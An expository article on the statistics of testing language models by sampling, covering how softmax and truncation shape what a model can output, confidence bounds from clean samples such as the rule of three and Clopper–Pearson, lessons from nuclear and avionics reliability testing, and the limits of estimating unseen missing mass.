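# Estimating from samples what a model can still produce, and bounding the probability of behaviour never seen

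## What is the set of responses a model can produce?

A large language model writes text by sampling one small piece at a time from a probability distribution, so it will often give different responses to the same prompt. To find out whether a model ever gives out dangerous instructions or invents a legal citation, people therefore usually start by sampling a number of responses and reading them. This shows only some of what the model can produce, and may miss the response the tester was worried about. How much we can learn about the unseen responses from a finite sample is a question in statistics, but answering it first requires defining what it means for a model to be able to produce a response.

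### How a response gets its probability

Language models read and produce text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. The loop ends when the program draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

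The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, write the product with the end token included. For a response of m tokens:

P(response) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁) × P(end | y₁ … yₘ)

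The last factor matters. Without it, the one-word response "Yes" would get the probability of every response that begins with "Yes".

The possible responses form a tree. The root is the prompt, each branch is a token, and each leaf is a complete response whose probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens, the tree has roughly 10⁶⁰¹ leaves, so nobody can list them all and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. For a given prompt and given decoding settings (the rules for sampling tokens from the model's scores), the probabilities of the leaves make up the model's output distribution.

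These probabilities do not necessarily add up to one. Du and colleagues give a toy model over two letters in which the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only a third, because the process can enter a state from which it never stops. They also prove that this cannot happen with a transformer, the design behind most current language models.

### Why almost nothing has probability zero

What the model computes directly is a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

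P(token) = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Since e raised to any finite power is positive, every token has a positive probability. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every response within the length limit is possible. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, regarded softmax's inability to return exact zeros as a limitation and proposed a replacement that can return them, but softmax remains standard in language models.

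Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use an example with three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Suppose, to keep the tree small, that the scores are the same at the second step and that every response stops after two tokens. There are nine responses:

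| Response | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.498 | 0.772 | 0.534 |
| ab, ba (each) | 0.183 | 0.105 | 0.197 |
| bb | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.072 |
| ac, ca (each) | 0.025 | 0.0019 | 0 |
| bc, cb (each) | 0.0091 | 0.00026 | 0 |
| cc | 0.0012 | 0.0000047 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the response cc comes up about once in 810 draws. Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between the scores and makes cc about 260 times rarer, though still possible.

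The zeros in the last column come from truncation, which removes low-ranked tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level (this p is a decoder setting, unrelated to the p used later for the probability of a behaviour). Here a and b have a total probability of 0.965, which exceeds the level of 0.95, so truncation removes c at both steps. This eliminates the five of the nine responses that contain c, which together had almost 7% of the probability.

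Truncation can thus remove things that were not especially rare. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that top-p at 0.95 can cut a word with a probability of 4%. After the word "Donald" at the start of a document, the older model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 leaves no other continuation. But truncation cuts only tokens that are unlikely in their context, so it does not remove responses that are improbable merely because they are long. A response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, yet it survives because none of its tokens ranked low.

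Computer arithmetic also rounds some probabilities to zero. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) reports that in 32-bit arithmetic, e raised to a power below about −103 becomes zero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) derives the same cutoff as a gap of about 103 between the highest and lowest scores. A token that far behind would otherwise have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁴, so no tester will ever notice the difference.

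### From what is possible to what is accessible

The set of responses with probability above zero is the support of the output distribution. Without truncation, it contains every string that the length limit allows, including gibberish. Training does not prevent this. Hewitt and colleagues explain that the training penalty for a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model does better by leaving a little probability on every word. They suggest thinking of a trained model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one. On that view, a string may be in the support only because of the nearly uniform part, so its presence there is not evidence of what the model has learned.

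Proving that a particular behaviour is in the support also helps little, because it leaves open whether any user would ever encounter it. Nazeri and colleagues searched the tree of Microsoft's Phi-4 model for responses to one prompt that contained any of three listed chemicals. Even with truncation to the top ten tokens, they proved that such responses had a total probability of at least 4 × 10⁻³⁴ at temperature 0.4 and at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at temperature 1. The true values may be far higher, since ordinary sampling with the same token budget ruled out only values above about a quarter.

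Researchers therefore ask the narrower question of which responses have a probability above some threshold. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, pick a positive threshold ε and call a mathematics problem accessible if the model's probability of solving it is greater than ε. Similarly, a response or behaviour is accessible at resolution ε if its probability exceeds ε, and it is then likely to appear at least once when the number of samples is well above 1/ε. The choice of ε depends on how the model is used. An event with a probability of one in 100,000 hardly matters to a person who sends ten prompts a day, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that answers a million.

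Accessibility is a fact about the model, and a tester cannot read it off directly. What the tester has is the empirical support, meaning whatever appeared at least once in a stated number of samples, n. Anything with a probability far below 1/n will usually be missing from it. Wu and colleagues gave a small open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a set of dice problems. With four attempts per problem it solved none of them, with 1,024 attempts it solved 48%, and with 8,192 it solved them all. The model was the same throughout, and only n had changed. (At budgets of this size, they caution, an answer checker that is wrong only now and then can also add to the count.)

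Decoding settings also change the empirical support. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A tester who uses a low temperature because the outputs look tidier is examining a different distribution from the one a user samples from at a higher temperature.

The prompt can have the largest effect on what a model produces. A word can be absent from the empirical support under one prompt and almost certain under another that adds a single clue. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models definitions and asked for the word. For the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When the prompt added that the word begins with u, the model produced "unilateralism" in 20 samples out of 20, while a fresh set of 20 without the hint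 again produced none. Xia and colleagues call this case unusually clean, but across the English words that models had failed to name, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by an average of 50 percentage points over a plain second try.

Chance also accounts for some of the failures. When Xia and colleagues drew 20 more samples from the original prompt, changing only the random draws, the missing word appeared for 11% of the English failures they retested.

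### Behaviours, detectors and two kinds of tolerance

Testers usually care about a behaviour, which is a set of responses, rather than one exact string. In practice, the set is whatever a specified detector would flag. Nazeri and colleagues mention three kinds of detector: a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, and a human moderator. The probability of a behaviour, p, is the sum of the probabilities of the responses in the set. It can be large even when each response is extremely rare. For example, a model may refuse a request nine times in ten, with those refusals spread over a million different wordings.

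The detector determines which behaviour is being tested, so a set of samples in which it flags nothing is clean only by that detector's criteria. A word list that contains the name of a chemical flags both a recipe that uses the name and a warning against that recipe. Nazeri and colleagues also require that a response, once harmful, stays harmful whatever follows. This works well enough for a forbidden word, but less well for a response that states a falsehood in order to correct it in the next sentence.

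The calculations also need independent samples. Each response must come from the same prompt and settings, with no influence from the responses drawn before it. (The tokens inside a response do depend on one another, which does no harm, because the unit that the tester counts is the whole response.)

Even then, a clean sample cannot show that p is zero. It can support a weaker statement with two tolerances. The first, ε, is the largest probability that the tester is willing to miss. The second, δ, is the permitted chance that an unlucky sample misses a behaviour more probable than ε. A statement that holds to within ε except with probability at most δ is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. Xia and colleagues note that if the target word is absent from 20 samples, its probability is below about 14% at 95% confidence, so ε is 0.14 and δ is 0.05. That bound is loose, because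 a word that the model produces on one draw in ten would still be absent from 20 samples about 12% of the time.

### Three questions about what did not appear

Suppose a model answers a prompt with a stock sentence 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over a million different answers, each with a probability of one in ten million. A tester draws 1,000 independent responses and sees the stock sentence about 900 times and about 100 of the rare answers.

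A tester may want to know how probable one named behaviour is when it did not appear in the samples. A behaviour is named if the tester defined it before looking at the samples, as Xia and colleagues did with their target word. If our tester had named one of the million rare answers, that answer would almost certainly not have appeared, and the tester could rightly conclude that it is rare. A simple formula links n, ε and δ in this case, and it does not depend on how many other responses there are.

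We may want to know whether every response more probable than ε has been seen. With ε at 1%, it has, because only the stock sentence is that probable. In general, this is harder to establish than a bound on one named behaviour, because when thousands of responses could be missed, the samples are likely to miss at least one, even if they are unlikely to miss any given one. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) address a question of this type. They treat outcomes below a probability threshold as negligible and calculate how many samples will reveal all the others, except with probability δ.

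Statisticians call the total probability of all unseen responses the missing mass. In the example it is just under 10%, because only a hundred of the million rare answers have appeared. The next response therefore has about one chance in ten of being new to the tester, even though the named answer is extremely rare and every response above 1% has already appeared. Whether a tester can neglect the responses below a threshold depends on how many there are. Cheng and colleagues sort outputs into a finite number of categories, such as toxic and non-toxic, so the discarded probability can never exceed the threshold multiplied by the number of categories, which is at most 2% for two categories and a threshold of 1%. For free text, the number of possible responses has hundreds of digits, so the same multiplication gives a figure far above 100% and sets no limit.

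## How many clean samples bound one named behaviour?

When a tester names one behaviour in advance, each response either shows it or does not, so bounding its probability is the same problem as bounding the chance of heads for a biased coin that has so far landed only tails.

### From a chance of missing to a sample size

If the behaviour has probability p, a single response fails to show it with probability 1 − p. For independent responses these chances multiply, so all n of them fail to show it with probability

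P(clean sample) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A behaviour with a probability of 1% is absent from 100 samples 37% of the time, and from 300 samples about 5% of the time.

The tester does not know p, but can choose n large enough that any behaviour with a probability of ε or more escapes with a chance of at most δ. Since (1 − p)ⁿ shrinks as p grows, the hardest of these behaviours to catch is one with p exactly equal to ε. It is enough to make sure of that one:

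(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln δ. Because ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly −ε, so n is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε. This approximation overestimates n by a sample or two, which is harmless.

| Largest probability one is willing to miss (ε) | Clean samples needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
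|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| one in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| one in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more samples, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples.

The same formula describes how many draws it takes for a behaviour to appear. The chance that it first appears on draw k is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p, since k − 1 misses must come before the hit. This is the geometric distribution. The behaviour first appears after draw n exactly when the first n draws are clean, so the chance of that is again (1 − p)ⁿ.

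A behaviour with probability p per draw takes 1/p draws to appear on average, but that many draws are not enough to be confident of seeing it. If the probability is one in a thousand, the average wait is 1,000 draws. Half the time the behaviour has appeared by draw 693, but 37% of the time it is still missing after 1,000, and it takes about 3,000 draws to bring that figure down to 5%. Earlier misses don't shorten the remaining wait, so after 1,000 draws without the behaviour, the average further wait is still 1,000.

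### From a clean sample to a bound

In practice the budget often fixes n, and the tester wants to know what a clean sample of that size has ruled out. Solving (1 − u)ⁿ = δ for u gives the upper bound

u = 1 − δ^(1/n)

Wu and colleagues apply this to mathematics problems that a model never solved in 8,192 attempts. With δ at 0.05, the bound on the model's chance of solving such a problem is about 0.000366, or one in 2,700. If the true chance were equal to that bound, 8,192 straight failures would happen 5% of the time, and less often if it were higher. Some of their comparisons used only 256 attempts per problem, which gives a bound of about 1.2%. Two problems can therefore both count as unsolved even though the bound for one is about thirty times higher than the bound for the other.

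At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the bound is very nearly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If 1,500 people take a new drug and none has a bad reaction, the reaction rate is below 3/1,500, or one in 500, at 95% confidence. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule is slightly too cautious for small samples. For the 20 samples that Xia and colleagues drew for each missing word, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

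The textbook margin of error fails when no sample shows the behaviour. The interval is the observed rate, p̂, plus or minus about two standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n. With no occurrences, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero. Lecture notes from MIT give this as the quickest way to see that the method is faulty. If a behaviour is possible but so rare that nearly every set of n samples is clean, nearly every interval calculated this way will miss the true rate.

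### What the confidence level refers to

The exact method that replaced it for many purposes comes from Clopper and Pearson's *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934). If many people draw samples and each states limits for the true proportion, a specified percentage of those statements will be correct. Clopper and Pearson defined that percentage as the confidence coefficient.

The 95% is thus a property of the procedure, not the probability that p lies below the bound for the model at hand. p is a fixed number, and a probability statement about it would need a prior belief about which values are plausible, which the calculation doesn't include. Suppose a behaviour's true probability is 0.0005 and a hundred testers each draw 8,192 samples. About 98 of them will see the behaviour at least once. One or two will get a clean sample and wrongly conclude that the probability is below 0.000366,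 with no way to detect the error from their own data.

A clean sample of 300 is compatible with any probability from zero up to about 1%, so the 1% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

That range always starts at zero. To get a lower bound above zero, a tester would have to show that very small values of p fit the data badly, but they fit a clean sample well. A clean sample of 8,192 is certain if p is zero and practically certain if p is one in a trillion, so a tester can't tell the two cases apart. A larger clean sample reduces the upper bound, though never to zero, and leaves the lower bound at zero. Nazeri and colleagues proved positive lower bounds for Phi-4 by searching the tree, not from clean samples.

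### When the behaviour turns up once or twice

A single occurrence shows that the behaviour is possible, if the detector was right. It also raises the upper bound on the behaviour's probability. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for k occurrences in n samples is the value of p at which k or fewer occurrences would happen with probability δ. When k = 0, this gives the formula already derived, (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. For larger k there is no such simple expression, but statistical software can compute the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which is the value below which a share 1 − δ of the distribution falls.

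| Occurrences in n samples | One-sided 95% upper bound | The same for n = 8,192 | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.000366 | 0 to 3.69/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.000579 | 0.025/n to 5.57/n |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 0.000768 | 0.24/n to 7.22/n |

The multiples of 1/n are approximations for large n. One occurrence raises the upper bound by a little more than half, and two roughly double it. The first occurrence also moves the lower end of the interval slightly above zero. With one occurrence in 8,192 samples, the two-sided interval runs from about one in 324,000 to about one in 1,470.

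The last column shows why software often reports 3.69/n for a clean sample when the rule of three gives 3/n. A two-sided interval splits its permitted error equally between its two limits, so at 95% confidence each limit gets 2.5%. The upper limit u then solves (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives about 3.69/n because ln(1/0.025) is 3.69. For a clean sample, the lower limit is zero and cannot be too high, so its 2.5% goes unused.

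A tester has to choose either the one-sided bound or the two-sided interval before sampling and keep to it, because switching to the one-sided bound only when the sample is clean breaks the 95% guarantee. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, went back to a consistent rule in 2007 for this reason. Suppose a behaviour has a true probability of 0.0033 and each sample contains 1,000 outputs. About 3.7% of samples are clean, and the tester who switches then states an upper bound of 0.003, which is too low. Another 2% contain eight or more occurrences, and the two-sided interval then lies entirely above the true probability. The total error is 5.6%, which exceeds the 5% that the guarantee allows.

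A classical interval also requires the sample size to be fixed in advance. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that its guarantee no longer holds if the tester picks n by looking at the results. Suppose a tester wants to show that a behaviour is rarer than 1% and plans 299 samples, but one hit appears. The Clopper–Pearson bound for one hit falls below 1% at 473 samples, so the tester draws another 174, sees no more hits, and concludes that the behaviour is rarer than 1%. Each calculation on its own has an error rate of 5%, but a behaviour with a probability of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time. Ray and Thakkar instead use a confidence sequence, a bound that stays valid at every sample size but is somewhat wider.

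Clopper–Pearson bounds are cautious by design. They are called *exact* because their error rate never exceeds the stated level, whatever p is, and it is often lower. If p is below about 3/n, for example, the one-sided upper bound cannot be wrong, because even a clean sample gives a bound above p. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the Clopper–Pearson interval as by far the most widely used exact interval and notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals.

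Testers now use the method on AI systems whose internals they cannot inspect. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) consider a buyer who receives a control program trained by reinforcement learning, such as one that adjusts the antennas of a telephone network. The buyer can only send the program inputs and observe its actions. The buyer runs it through N simulated episodes and counts an episode as a failure if the program misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. If only safety violations counted, a program could avoid them all by ending every episode immediately. The buyer accepts the program only if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is below a chosen threshold. Because the guarantee requires independent trials, GS and colleagues restart the simulator from a fresh random state before each episode.

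### The fifty-nine runs of nuclear safety

Engineers have long used 59, the first sample size in the table. The physicist and statistician Walter Shewhart had asked for a way to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts, and the statistician Samuel Wilks responded with what he called tolerance limits. In 1941 Wilks published a method for calculating the sample size these limits require.

Instead of bounding the probability of a fixed behaviour, as the tester does, Wilks fixed the probability and wanted a measured value that, say, 95% of the parts would stay below. His solution was to measure n parts and take the highest value. That value is too low only if all n parts fall below the true 95th percentile, which happens with probability 0.95ⁿ. The smallest n that brings this probability below 5% is 59. The argument works for any continuous distribution, so the engineer need not assume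 that the measurements follow a bell curve.

Nuclear engineers use the method on computer simulations of accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. They don't know the exact values of many physical inputs, so they draw them at random, run the simulation 59 times, and take the worst result for a quantity such as the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. If that result is within the legal limit, they can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would be too. In the phrase "95/95", one number is the share of runs, 1 − ε, and the other is the confidence, 1 − δ. *NON-PARAMETRIC ORDER STATISTICS* reports that a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes a 95% probability as sufficient for this kind of analysis. That standard is far too weak for most questions about language models, where a 5% rate of dangerous answers would be unacceptable.

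Wilks' method needs only 59 runs, which is useful when each run takes a lot of computing, but its result is imprecise. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that it tends to overestimate the 95th percentile substantially. This is expected because the highest of 59 values has, on average, one-sixtieth of the distribution above it, so it falls near the 98th percentile.

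An engineer can reduce the overshoot by using the second-highest value from a larger sample. Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, drew graphs for such cases from the equation

1 − α = I_β(n − m + 1, m)

where α is the confidence level, β is the share of the population that the limit covers, and I is the incomplete beta function. Taking the highest value corresponds to m = 1, and the right-hand side is then simply βⁿ. Taking the second-highest corresponds to m = 2 and needs 93 runs for 95/95, and the third-highest needs 124. These are also the sample sizes at which a tester can tolerate one or two occurrences of a behaviour and still bound its probability at 5%.

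### Where testing runs out

Some systems must meet the requirements at the bottom of the table. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft and 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor on urban trains. Even at the aircraft limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% probability of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

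The same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how much testing it would take to demonstrate such a figure, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They started from the formula for a clean sample. If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs per hour, its probability of running t hours without failure is (1 − p)ᴷᵗ. For a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight means a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The average wait for a single failure is then ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel reduces this to 114 years, but they observe that budgets rarely allow more than ten. By the rule of three, a clean test at 95% confidence would take three times as long as the average wait.

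Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by estimating a program's future reliability from its record. They calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for some period without failing has even odds of running for the same period again without failing. The observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to another billion. Their argument is Bayesian, but they note that the classical one generally gives a result within a factor of ten of theirs, unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

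Engineers had hoped to get round this by finding and fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which programmers cut one program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008 by removing six bugs. A line fitted to these figures implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aircraft standard, and that the last would take 340,000 years to appear. The easy faults appear first, and each later one takes longer to find and reduces the failure probability by less when fixed. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so earlier confidence in the program does not simply carry over. The same problem arises when a developer retrains a language model after a bad response, because the old samples came from a different output distribution.

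Another hope was that redundancy would help. If three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version has a one in a million chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence allows. The tester would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which requires the same impossibly long test as before.

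These results do not rule out statistical testing in general. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli themselves found an exception in which the million-year test shrinks to 16 days, because the system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They thought this too optimistic for real systems, partly because checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

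A language model is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, because the tester counts responses and can generate many at once. At 1,000 responses a second, three billion would take about 35 days. Generating them would be expensive, and a detector would have to judge every one.

Ray and Thakkar do the current version of the calculation for ordinary software. Certifying a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. They then show how much a partial proof can reduce that number. If one can prove that the program never fails outside a region of inputs with total probability w, about 3w/10⁻⁹ clean runs sampled only from that region are enough. That is three million runs if w is one in a thousand, and 3,000 if w is one in a million. If w is below 10⁻⁹, no sampling is necessary.

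The saving depends on proving that some inputs cannot cause the fault. In one of their examples, a safety monitor takes a number as input, usually a small one, and the fault can occur only at 50 or above. A single query to an automated solver rules out the fault for all smaller inputs, which make up 99.4% of the total, so each sample from the remainder is worth 176 samples from the whole. Their tool does this for programs that do simple arithmetic on whole numbers, and the calculation assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input will occur in use. A tester who has only a language model's responses cannot rule out any inputs in advance, so w is one and the full three billion samples are needed.

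## Do clean samples bound everything that was not seen?

After 299 clean samples, a tester can say with 95% confidence that one named behaviour has a probability below 1%. That limit does not apply to the total probability of everything that did not appear.

Suppose a model has a million equally likely responses to a prompt. A sample of 299 contains at most 299 different ones, so at least 999,701 remain unseen. Together these have at least 99.97% of the probability, so the next response will almost certainly be new. Yet each has a probability of only one in a million, so if the tester had named one of them before sampling, an upper limit of 1% on its probability would have been correct. It would be a mistake to apply that limit to all the unseen responses together.

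### No sample size works for every model

If the tester knew that there were exactly a million equally likely responses, more sampling would solve the problem, because about 4.6 million samples would bring the unseen share down to 1%. Without some knowledge of this kind, no sample size is enough.

To prove this, suppose the missing mass after n samples were guaranteed to be at most m, where m is below 1, for every model. Take a model with N equally likely responses, where N is larger than n/(1 − m). The sample contains at most n different responses, and their total probability is at most n/N, which is less than 1 − m. The missing mass is therefore above m in every possible sample. For example, a guarantee of at most 50% after a million samples fails for any model with more than two million equally likely responses. Free text allows vastly more responses than that, so such models are possible.

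For any fixed distribution, the missing mass shrinks towards zero as samples accumulate. But Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, prove that it can shrink arbitrarily slowly. For any sequence of numbers below 1 that decreases to zero, some distribution has an expected missing mass above that sequence at every sample size. They build this distribution by including many outcomes so rare that, for every n, n samples will probably miss nearly all of them.

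The simplest way to bound the expected missing mass is to cap the number of kinds of response, but there are others. Berend and Kontorovich also count how many kinds have probabilities within a factor of two of one another. The expected missing mass is at most a constant times the largest such count, divided by n. If each kind is half as probable as the one before, the count is one, and 300 samples leave only about 0.5% of the probability unseen on average, even though there are infinitely many kinds. A model that can word the same refusal in a million ways is far from having such a small count.

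The samples contain some information about what is missing, and the usual estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of everything unseen, uses the responses that appeared exactly once. However, *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimate can be accurate in relative terms for every distribution. The proof starts with outcomes whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and splits each one after the first into two versions, one three times as likely as the other. Suppose a sample contains everything up to a certain point, but only one version of the last outcome. The tester can't tell whether that version is the common one or the rare one, and the missing mass is 7/5 as large if it is the rare one. Since the sample is the same in both cases, any method gives the same estimate in both and is wrong in at least one.

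This result matters more in principle than in practice. The proof guarantees an error of only one part in ten thousand, with a similarly small probability, but it does so at arbitrarily large sample sizes. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues later found a simpler proof using Bayesian methods, in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018).

### Seeing every response above a threshold

A tester can still establish that every response with a probability of at least ε has appeared in the samples, without assuming anything about how many responses are possible.

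Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1/ε responses can be that probable. With ε at 1%, there are at most a hundred. Each of them is absent from n samples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. Mathematicians call this the union bound. Here it gives

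P(some response with probability at least ε is missing) ≤ (1/ε) × e^(−εn)

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ (1/ε) × ln(1/(εδ))

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 760 samples.

| ε | Samples for one named behaviour, at 95% confidence | Samples for every response with probability at least ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | about 760 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 9,900 |
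| one in a million | about 3 million | about 16.8 million |
| one in a billion | about 3 billion | about 23.7 billion |

The extra samples are needed. Suppose a model has exactly a hundred responses, each with a probability of 1%. After 299 samples, each response has a 5% chance of being absent, so on average about five of the hundred are absent. The chance that all hundred have appeared is below 1% after 299 samples and about 95% after 760.

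But this result does not limit the missing mass. In the model with a million equally likely responses, no response has a probability above 1%, so the claim that the tester has "seen every response above 1%" is true even before the tester draws a sample.

### Bounding the total for a limited number of kinds

A tester can limit the missing mass in advance by sorting responses into a fixed number of kinds, k, such as twenty topics or the twenty options in a multiple-choice question.

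At the end of the test, some set of kinds is missing. The tester doesn't know beforehand which set it will be, but there are only 2ᵏ possible sets, because each kind is either in the set or not. If the missing mass is ε or more, then some set with a total probability of at least ε has gone entirely unseen. For any one such set, the chance of that is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, just as for a named behaviour. Adding up over all the sets gives

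P(missing mass ≥ ε) ≤ 2ᵏ × e^(−εn)

This is at most δ when

n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 20 kinds, with ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, n is 1,686. The sum runs over about a million sets, but n depends on the logarithm of that number, so each further kind adds only about 69 samples.

A more obvious method needs many more samples. The tester could sample enough to make sure of seeing every kind whose probability is at least ε/k, since the unseen kinds would then total less than ε. For the same figures this takes about 12,000 samples. It takes so many because it rules out missing even one kind whose probability is 0.05%, while the tester only cares whether the missing kinds add up to 1%.

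The number of samples required still rises in proportion to k. For a million kinds, the formula gives about 69 million samples, and if every string of text is its own kind, the number has hundreds of digits. Coarser kinds require fewer samples but weaken the conclusion. With twenty topics, the missing mass is the probability that the next response falls under a topic that has not yet appeared. One harmless answer about chemistry marks chemistry as seen, and the bound then does not cover anything else the model may write about chemistry. Adding a category called "other" makes the list complete but has the same problem, since the first odd response marks the whole category as seen.

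### How much is missing on average

The expected missing mass has an exact formula. A kind with probability pᵢ adds pᵢ to the missing mass if it is absent, and it is absent with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so

E[missing mass] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Very common kinds add little to this sum because the sample almost never misses them, and each very rare kind adds little because its probability is so small. Berend and Kontorovich show with basic calculus that p(1 − p)ⁿ is greatest when p = 1/(n + 1), where it is less than 1/(en), with e about 2.718. With k kinds, the expected missing mass is therefore at most k/(en). For 20 kinds, this bound is 2.5% after 299 samples and 0.44% after 1,686.

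The true figure may be far lower. If the 20 kinds are equally likely, the expected missing mass after 299 samples is about two in ten million. But if one kind has about 94% of the probability and each of the other 19 has one in 300, it is 2.3%, which is nearly as high as the bound. Berend and Kontorovich prove that once n is somewhat larger than k, the worst distribution always has one common kind and many equally rare ones. A safety-trained model that nearly always refuses, and otherwise does one of many unusual things, would be close to this worst case.

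Each further sample lowers the expected missing mass by less than the one before. With a hundred equally likely kinds, the first hundred samples bring it down from 100% to 37%, the next hundred to 13%, and the next to 5%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses this to divide a limited number of samples among many prompts. Its method aims to give the user a set of answers that contains the correct one with, for example, 90% probability. For each prompt, it samples until one more sample would reduce the estimated missing mass by less than a threshold. If the correct answer may still be among the unseen ones, it adds a label called "Everything Else" to the set. This keeps the guarantee, but the label gives the user no information about what the correct answer is.

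An unlucky sample can miss more than the average, so a bound on the average does not by itself give 95% confidence. Mourtada (2025) shows in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* that, up to constant factors, the tester needs the larger of two sample sizes. The first is the size that brings the expected missing mass down to ε. The second is ln(1/δ)/ε, which is approximately the sample size for one named behaviour. This second requirement is usually unavoidable because some group of kinds will have a total probability close to ε, and an unlucky sample can miss the whole group. The constants in the proof run into the thousands, so the result is useful for seeing how the requirement grows, but not for choosing n.

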